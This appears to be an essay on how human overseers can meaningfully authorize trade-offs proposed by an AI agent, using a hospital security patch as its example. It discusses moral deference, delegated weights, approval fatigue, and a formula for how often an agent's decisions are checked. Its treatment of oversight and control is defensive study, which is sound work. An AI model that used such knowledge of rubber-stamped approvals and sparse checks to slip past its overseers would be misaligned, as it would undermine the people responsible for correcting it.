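Some influences on how people weigh outcomes are still better than others. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded in 1993 that someone helping people express their values should work less like an archaeologist uncovering what is there and more like an architect building something sound. If the officer reaches a weight after seeing the figures in several forms, and still accepts it after hearing what it implies in other cases, that weight is sounder than one that came from whichever sentence was at the top of the screen. Forming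 a weight resembles making one of Chang's commitments, except that Chang's chooser puts her will behind an option, while many participants in the trolley study didn't realize they had adopted anything.

### What helps

Warnings don't seem to be enough to stop AI from influencing people's decisions. In the trolley study, advice labelled as ChatGPT's swayed people almost as much as the same advice credited to "a moral advisor". Green and Chen's participants were influenced even though they had been told what the algorithm predicted and how accurate it was. Krügel and colleagues suggest teaching people to ask a chatbot for alternative arguments, which is sensible, but they didn't test it.

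Medicine has much more experience of helping people through decisions that depend on values. A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options, gives the probable results of each, and helps the patient to think about which results matter most to her. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, has repeatedly pooled the trials. Its 2024 update, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care:

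| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |

The aids cost little time. Consultations ran about a minute and a half longer when doctor and patient used one together.

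The evidence on knowledge is about as strong as research on decisions gets, but the evidence on values needs more careful interpretation. A common measure of a choice requires the patient both to know enough and to choose in line with what she says matters to her, so an aid could raise the score by teaching her the facts without helping her with her values. If preferences form during the process, the aid may have influenced both the values she reported and the treatment she chose. A match between them shows that she was consistent, which is worth having, but not that the aid uncovered values she already held.

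The trials also concern decisions about people's own health, while the officer decides for others, perhaps several times a night. Some features of the decision aids should still carry over. The agent could give a figure for every outcome it mentions, word each one both as a loss and as a gain, and hold back its recommendation until she has looked at the two plans. It could also ask her in the afternoon, before she sees tonight's forecast, how many exposures a delay is worth. Suppose she answers 15 and then approves the patch, which makes sense only if a delay is worth no more than 12.5 exposures. She may have learned that the appointments are routine eye tests, which is a good reason to change her mind, or a red warning on the screen may have frightened her. The agent can't tell which, but it can show her both the earlier answer and tonight's choice and ask which she stands by.

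## Must the overseer understand the trade-off to authorize it?

Suppose every figure in the agent's request has passed its checks and the security officer approves Plan A. Whether she has authorized the plan or only clicked a button may depend on why she approved it. Three officers could press the same button for different reasons:

| Basis for approval | Why she approves | What would have made her refuse |
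|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She thinks 2,500 fewer expected exposures are worth 200 delays | A worse trade, such as 500 delays for the same gain |
| Trust | The agent, or the team that built it, has been reliable | News that the agent had misled another hospital |
| Checkable claims | Every figure passed her tests | A figure that turned out to be wrong |

All three officers are responding to something that matters, but only the one who relies on understanding is responding to the trade-off. Checks only catch false requests, so an officer who relied on them alone would approve delaying 5,000 appointments to prevent one exposure, as long as both numbers were right. If an officer can authorize a trade-off without understanding it, then, the approval has to rest on trust as well as checks.

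### An approval that no trade-off would have changed

The first argument for requiring understanding concerns what an approval settles:

1. The hospital asks for approval partly so that someone with authority decides how much delays count against exposures.
2. An approval that an officer would have given whatever the trade-off was doesn't reveal her weight, which is why an agent can't learn it from careless clicks.
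3. If she always approves this way, her weight never stops a plan either.
4. So she hasn't decided the trade-off. Whoever proposed the plan decided it.

Suppose the agent sends 300 accurate requests in a year, and 40 of them are bad trades by the officer's own standards. If she approves all 300, those 40 go ahead, just as they would have without her.

The hospital can test for this by occasionally slipping in a request that no defensible weight would justify, and cancelling the work before it starts. If the board thinks any weight from 8 to 20 is defensible, a plan that causes 500 delays to prevent 2,500 exposures would work as a test, because its break-even weight is 5. An officer who approves it either hasn't weighed the outcomes or is using a weight the board would reject. If an officer refused ten out of ten such requests, that would be encouraging, but the officer could still have a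 long-run miss rate of about a quarter.

An approval can reflect the officer's own weighing of the trade-off even if someone else would have forced her to approve. Suppose the head of IT has privately decided to order her to approve if she hesitates. She would then have approved tonight whatever the trade-off, but she never hesitated, because she read the request, weighed it and liked it. Her approval still reflects her own weighing, because the test is whether her own way of deciding would have led to a different answer if the trade-off had been different.

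Even after the repair, the argument doesn't show that a careless approval is void. People with authority can use it badly, and an agent that acts on a careless click may be following its rules exactly. But if the hospital added the approval step to get a decision about delays and exposures, a careless click doesn't provide that decision.

### Taking someone's word for what matters

The officer might fill the gap by trusting the agent about the trade-off as well as the figures. The agent writes that preventing 2,500 exposures matters more than avoiding 200 delays, and she believes it because the agent wrote it. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* defines this kind of deference as coming to believe a claim merely because one discovers that someone else believes it.

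Many philosophers find it odd to accept a moral claim on someone else's word. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody objects if he takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but if he takes her word that eating them is wrong, and acts on it without asking for a reason, he seems to have skipped something he should have done himself. Andow (2020), in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, confirmed by experiment that people treat moral and non-moral testimony differently.

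In *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath calls the oddness of moral deference a "datum" for a theory of morality to explain. She has also used it to raise a problem for moral realists. If there are moral truths, as there are truths about geography, it is unclear why people are happy to defer to a geographer but uneasy about deferring to a moral expert.

Hills considers several explanations. If there were no moral knowledge to pass on, the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgments, but people who refuse to defer want to make their own. If reliable moral advisers are hard to find, people have the same reason to doubt their own judgment. Hills's own answer is that deferring can give a person moral knowledge without moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. An officer who understands why waiting is right tonight can follow somebody's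 explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can infer the verdict from the reasons, give the reasons for the verdict, and do both for a similar case that differs in some detail.

Hills values these abilities partly because a person who acts on them acts for the right reasons, which makes the action morally worthy as well as right. A patient whose scan is late has little interest in whether the officer deserves moral credit, but she does have an interest in whether the officer can handle a case that differs in some detail. If the agent tells the officer on Monday that waiting is right and gives no reason, the officer can't tell whether it is still right on Tuesday, when the appointments are for eye tests instead of chemotherapy. The officer has to ask the agent again every night, and before long the agent is setting the hospital's priorities.

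*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation, which fits the hospital case well. On this view, moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. The agent's past forecasts show that it predicts better than the officer. It has no similar record of weighing outcomes well, because nobody has a set of correct weights to compare its own with.

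### The case for deferring

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch holds that people have a duty to minimize the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. If a moral expert is more likely to be right, this duty can make deferring to her admirable, and sometimes obligatory.

Suppose the officer gets such trade-offs right seven times in ten and a colleague gets them right nine times in ten. If the officer relies on her own judgment instead of the colleague's, she triples the risk of a wrong decision, from 10% to 30%. Patients bear the added risk, and the only thing they gain is that she made the decision herself.

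Deferring also seems plainly right in some cases. Hills describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* adds the cases of young children and sociopaths. It also suggests that ordinary adults should perhaps almost always defer if they could learn a moral fact that way and learning it otherwise would be a substantial burden.

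Paulina Sliwa, whose argument Hills also reports, thinks some of the examples are misleading. If someone has to ask whether killing innocent people is wrong, his ignorance is alarming, but asking is the best thing he can do about it. Likewise, it would be worrying if an officer needed the agent to tell her that late chemotherapy is bad, but being unsure whether a delay is worth 8 exposures or 20 is much more ordinary, and there is nothing shameful about wanting advice on it.

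Even Hills doesn't think deferring is always wrong. She says that people who lack moral understanding should sometimes do as they are told, although this is less than ideal, much as someone who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't copy a temperate person who can.

Enoch's argument is strong, but two things limit what it shows about AI approval. First, the duty to minimize risk favours deferring only if the officer can tell who is more reliable. In the example, nobody could have measured the reliability rates of seven in ten and nine in ten. Hills replies to this sort of doubt that a person needs only someone with the right experience and good judgment about the question at hand, not someone who is right about every moral question. A nurse on the chemotherapy ward might qualify. But much of what the nurse knows is factual, such as what a late session does to a patient's chances and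 to her family. The nurse can tell the officer these facts, so that the officer has reasons and not only a verdict.

Second, the officer has to know what she is deferring about. She could defer to the nurse about how much a delay matters, and she might be right to. But if she doesn't know that the plan delays anyone, she has overlooked the delays, not deferred to anyone's view about them. Under Enoch's defence, she can therefore rely on someone else's judgment of how much an outcome matters, but she still has to know which outcomes she is weighing.

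Enoch's account of why deference seems fishy also suggests that an agent should give reasons with its advice. He connects moral judgments with emotions directed at particular things. An officer who knows only that delaying is wrong may care about doing right without caring about the people whose scans are late. Enoch also thinks the unease extends to any opaque evidence, which indicates that something is wrong but not why. An agent that gives its reasons removes much of that opacity.

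*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that, on expert questions, a person should treat an AI system's output as a contributory reason, to weigh with everything else she knows, and not as a replacement for her own judgment. This proposal seems even better suited to weights. If the officer leans towards 10 and the agent argues for 18 because thirty of the patients have been waiting since spring, she can look them up and adjust. If the agent only writes "18", she has hardly anything to add to her own view.

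### Delegating the weights

People also often let others weigh outcomes for them. Most patients have never thought about how their hospital balances privacy against punctuality. A board can set a standing rule that one delay counts as much as 15 privacy exposures, and the officer who applies it may never have decided for herself how the two compare.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of this kind for whole societies. He thinks citizens should choose a society's aims, and legislators, with the help of experts, should find the means. His chapter in *Deliberative Systems* gives the practical reason that understanding a policy in detail is a full-time job, and citizens already have jobs and are entitled to some rest after work. The economist Anthony Downs had earlier argued that one vote has so little effect on an election that voters have no selfish reason to study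 the issues at all.

Christiano thinks the division works only if knowledge passes between its parts. If legislators ignore economists who know what a trade policy will do, they choose the means without knowing the effects. At the hospital, the board has to learn from clinicians what delays do to patients before it sets a weight.

The philosopher Jason Brennan criticizes Christiano's proposal in *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He compares citizens to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to go and leaves the sailing to him. The owner can at least see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But voters who elect a Full Employment Party and then see unemployment double can't tell whether the party failed or did as well as anyone could have.

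A hospital board can avoid much of this problem by stating the trade-off as a number. If it tells the agent to count one delay as 15 exposures, anyone with the forecasts can check whether each choice followed from that number. They can then identify a wrong choice even when no harm follows, and attribute a breach after a correct choice to bad luck. If the board only tells the agent to "take privacy seriously" and a breach follows, it will be in the same position as Brennan's voters.

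Brennan also doubts that citizens can judge values, and mentions philosophy students who can't grasp the basics of the subject even when their grades depend on it. That is weak evidence, because a student can fail an exam on theories of justice and still know how much she would mind a late scan.

His best objection is that nobody can choose sensible aims without knowing the trade-offs involved. A voter who prefers protecting the environment to economic growth needs some idea of how much growth she would give up for how much protection. Likewise, a board member who votes for 15 without knowing how many people it will delay, or how many exposures it will prevent, has chosen the number arbitrarily. Delegating therefore shifts the work of understanding the trade-off to whoever sets the policy, who must do it at that point.

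A trade-off can go unweighed without anyone noticing. Suppose the board's policy is to follow the security officer's professional judgment, the officer habitually follows the agent's recommendation, and the agent has instructions to comply with the board's policy. Each has a respectable reason for relying on the next, but none of them has weighed the trade-off.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's goals must remain traceable to people or institutions with the authority to set and revise them, even when machines do all the routine checking. In the hospital's circle, the authority traces back from the agent to the board, then to the officer, and then to the agent again. A board could break the circle by setting a weight itself, or by asking the officer to choose and defend one each year.

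### The terms of exchange

These arguments don't require the officer to understand everything about the plan. To authorize it, she needs to grasp the terms of exchange, meaning what she is paying, what she gets for it, and what else she could have done. For Plan A there are five:

| Term | At the hospital | What can go wrong if she doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| What the plan gives up | 200 appointments run late | She approves delays she would have refused |
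| What it gains | The chance of a breach falls from 3% to 0.5%, or 2,500 fewer expected exposures | She pays too much for too little |
| The alternatives | Wait for the weekend, or move the appointments first | She accepts delays that nobody needed |
| The break-even weight | 12.5 exposures per delay | She can't tell whether the plan fits her weight or the board's |
| What nobody can undo | Intruders keep the records they copy, and some treatments can't wait | She treats a permanent loss like a postponed one |

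She doesn't need to know how the patch closes the flaw, which server restarts first, or what statistical method produced the 3%. Those details affect whether the claims are true, and for that she can rely on other people's checks or a good track record. Such evidence can support the figures in the first two rows, but it can't replace her own knowledge of the trade-off.

The mechanism does matter when it is part of the trade-off. If the patch works by scanning every message that staff send, approving the plan means giving up staff privacy, and that loss belongs in the first row. The officer needs to hear about it, however little she knows about software.

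Irreversible losses need a separate entry because an average can hide them. Suppose a patch would prevent 2,500 exposures but delay 200 patients. An officer who counts an ordinary delay as 10 exposures puts the harm at 2,000 and approves the patch. But suppose 198 of the patients will get a new slot within a week and the other two will lose their chance of a transplant, which she would count as 1,000 exposures each. By her own standards, the harm is 198 × 10 + 2 × 1,000, or 3,980, and she should wait.

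Asking the officer how many delays would have made her refuse would show whether she has grasped the terms. If she says 250, she is using a weight of 10, which fits her approval. If she says 150, she has contradicted her approval, and the agent should show her the figures again. If her values leave the choice open over some range, she may say that she would certainly patch below 125 and certainly wait above 312, which is also a good answer. An officer who can't give any answer probably hasn't looked at the figures.

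The question gets harder with more outcomes. A plan that affects delays, exposures, overtime and the budget needs three weights to compare them, so no single break-even number describes it. The agent could then report whichever weight is closest to the value that would change the choice. For example, it could tell the officer that the plan is better unless she thinks an hour of overtime is worse than half a delay, and that no reasonable weight for the budget would change the result.

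Requiring the officer to grasp the terms of exchange satisfies both arguments for understanding. If she knows at what point she would have refused, her approval depends on the trade-off. She can also decide Tuesday's request by applying the same terms to the new numbers. The requirement is compatible with Enoch's view, since she may take the weight from the board, a nurse or even the agent, as long as she knows what it applies to. Meeting the requirement doesn't ensure a good decision, because she could fully understand a bad trade-off and still accept it.

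It also gives power to whoever writes the list of terms. The values laundering Caputo warned about could recur if a tidy summary leaves out the nurses at the other site, so the hospital should ask the people a plan affects whether the list is complete.

### Outcomes the overseer has no concepts for

The requirement is easy to meet when the outcomes are late appointments and stolen files, but a more capable agent might propose a plan whose effects the officer can't describe.

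An overseer who doesn't understand a trade-off often lacks only a word for one of the outcomes. A hospital administrator in 1900 who was asked to approve a plan that might expose patients' genetic data would never have heard of a gene. But someone could tell her that strangers might learn which patients' grandchildren will probably fall ill, before the families know. She could weigh that against late appointments as well as anyone today, because she already cares about the things it would affect.

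Sometimes a trade-off can't be fully translated in this way. Suppose thousands of AI agents negotiate with each other over beds, drugs and operating rooms, and the hospital's agent proposes a change that would lower a measure of the negotiations' stability by 12%. The agent can list a few consequences in plain words, such as more last-minute cancellations, but it reports that the list covers only part of what the measure captures. Engineers might confirm the 12%, but the officer still couldn't say how much of this stability she would give up to avoid one delay, or at what percentage she would refuse, so her approval couldn't rest on understanding the trade-off.

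The officer has better options than guessing. The agent could look for a plan that leaves the measure alone, even if familiar outcomes would be somewhat worse. Or, if the change is reversible, the hospital could try it on one ward for a week and let her see what a lower number is like. Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, which people usually acquire by practice rather than by being told, and a short trial would give the officer some practice.

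Neither option helps if every available plan has irreversible effects. Enoch's argument is strongest in this case, because an overseer who can't judge the outcomes at all will probably do less harm by following the most reliable adviser she can find. But her approval is then a choice of adviser, based on her evidence about its reliability, and nobody should record it as a decision that 12% less stability was worth accepting. Because she can't judge the trade-off, it would make sense to give such an approval a spending limit and an end date.

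### Two thousand requests a day

A more ordinary failure happens when there are too many requests. If the agent sends 2,000 in an eight-hour shift, the officer has 14.4 seconds for each. If she needs four minutes to understand each trade-off, she can do so for only 120 requests, and she will approve the other 1,880 without understanding them.

She could approve a policy instead. The agent could act alone whenever every weight the board considers defensible leads to the same plan, as in Kangyu Wang's ensemble, and bring her the other cases. If 5% of requests are unclear in this way, she gets 100 a day, which she has time to read. Faas and colleagues report that people in the grading workshop also felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, to make sure those grades were fair.

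The policy is itself a trade-off, and the officer has to know its terms too. Suppose the agent carries out 1,200 routine patches in a day and each delays three appointments. Each patch may be well worth its delays, but together they delay 3,600 appointments, a number that appears in none of the requests. If most of the delays fall on one clinic, or the same man loses his slot nine times, the combined harm may be much greater than the sum of the individual harms. The person who approves the policy needs the expected totals, and the policy needs a cap that stops the agent when the actual totals exceed them.

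Somebody also has to check that the agent is following the policy. Li and colleagues give a formula for how often. If each decision is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then a run of *L* decisions is entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. The longest run that still meets a chosen target τ is:

*L* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* at 95% and τ at 50%, the formula allows 13 decisions between checks. With *p* at 99.9%, it allows 692, so a better agent needs far fewer checks. Setting the target τ again means choosing how much risk to accept. Li and colleagues add that somebody should check before any serious irreversible action, whatever the formula gives.

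The formula measures correctness against a standard that somebody has already set. An agent could apply the board's weight without error for years after that weight had gone out of date, for example because the hospital had started to store genetic tests and each exposed record now did more harm. Checking the agent's work more often wouldn't reveal this, so the board has to review the weight itself, both on a separate schedule and whenever the kind of outcome changes.

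### Which decisions people want to keep

Which approvals should stay with a person also depends on what people are willing to hand over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. They described 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from every area, and answered how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole thing. The scale ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). These are six of the nine areas:

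| Area | Average | Share who would hand over the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Workplace | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Across all nine areas, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. In the remaining 69.0%, they wanted to share the work. For mental health, they wanted the AI to do none of the task in 31.8% of ratings.

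When Wheeler and colleagues asked how the AI should do the task, many people described an agent that carries out the steps and leaves the final decision to them. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this bounded autonomy. Their evidence for it is weaker than the label suggests, since only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI does. But the researchers hadn't prompted people to mention this, and they didn't ask the question of people who wanted no AI at all, so the true share who want a final say is probably higher.

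Trust was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. People who rated their trust in the AI one point higher on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation, after the researchers allowed for other differences. Whether a task affected people they cared about made no detectable difference. This is a little worrying for the hospital, because it suggests that someone who trusts the agent may hand over a decision that affects other people as readily as one that affects herself. But the participants were picturing everyday tasks, not a vote on strangers' medical care.

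All of the participants had used AI before, 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and 62% felt positive about it. The general public would probably hand over less to AI. The survey questions were also about whole tasks, so the results can't show whether people would let AI search for flights but choose between a cheap one and an early one themselves.

Shao and colleagues, cited by Wheeler and colleagues, studied 844 tasks in 104 occupations and found that for nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. Some workers may have underestimated the technology. But if people wanted control only to catch the machine's mistakes, the gap should shrink as the machines improve. The studies haven't yet run long enough to show whether it does.

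### Whose weights may the overseer apply?

Someone choosing a flight can use her own weights, because she will be the one on the plane. The hospital's officer is choosing for other people. Li and colleagues separate the principal, who has the authority to set an AI system's goals, from the beneficiaries, whose interests the system should serve. At the hospital, the board is the principal and the patients are the beneficiaries, and the officer acts for both. Suppose their weights differ:

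| Whose weight | Exposures per delay | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own | 5 | Patch tonight |
| The board's published weight | 15 | Wait |
| Average of the 200 patients with appointments | 40 | Wait |
| Average of the 100,000 people with records | 6 | Patch tonight |

The officer has the weakest claim to set the weight, because the hospital hired her to protect its computers. If she uses 5 when the board has published 15, she acts like Simon's fire chief who preferred parks. If she thinks 15 is indefensible, she can refuse to decide and send the case back to the board. The weight she would choose counts only where the board has left her room, for instance by publishing a range of 8 to 20 and asking her to use her judgment within it.

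The people affected don't agree on a weight, so the overseer can't simply adopt theirs, even if that sounds fairer. In a simple vote, the 100,000 people with records could delay the 200 with appointments for a tiny gain in everyone else's safety. Listening only to the 200 could leave the flaw open however dangerous it became. Averaging everyone's answers gives each person equal influence, although a delay may mean one patient loses an hour and another loses her remission. Someone has to choose how to combine the answers, and that choice is also a value judgment.

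Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers the same problem for AI systems in general. He asks who has the right to decide which values these systems follow when people disagree, and how to prevent some people from imposing their values on others. He argues that learning from people's existing choices won't settle this, because somebody must still decide whose choices to learn from. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than identify the true moral theory and build it in.

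This is a reason to use the board's published weight by default, provided the board has heard from both groups of patients. It is reasonable to hold the board to Christiano's standard for democratic discussion, that everyone's views and interests get a fair hearing.

The board's weight may still favour the board. A breach could bring the hospital a fine and bad headlines, while the costs of a late appointment fall mostly on the patient. A board that weighted exposures heavily for that reason would be protecting itself, and an officer who applied the weight faithfully would be helping it do so. Li and colleagues say their framework can't judge whether a principal's standard is legitimate, and they leave that to society. For a hospital, this could mean a regulator or a patients' council with the power to challenge the weight.

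Each patient, though, should be the judge of how much she minds moving her own appointment. The hospital could text all 200 in the afternoon and ask. If 120 reply that another day suits them equally well, only 80 unwanted delays remain and the break-even weight rises from 12.5 to 31.25. The officer's weight of 5 and the board's weight of 15 then lead to the same plan.
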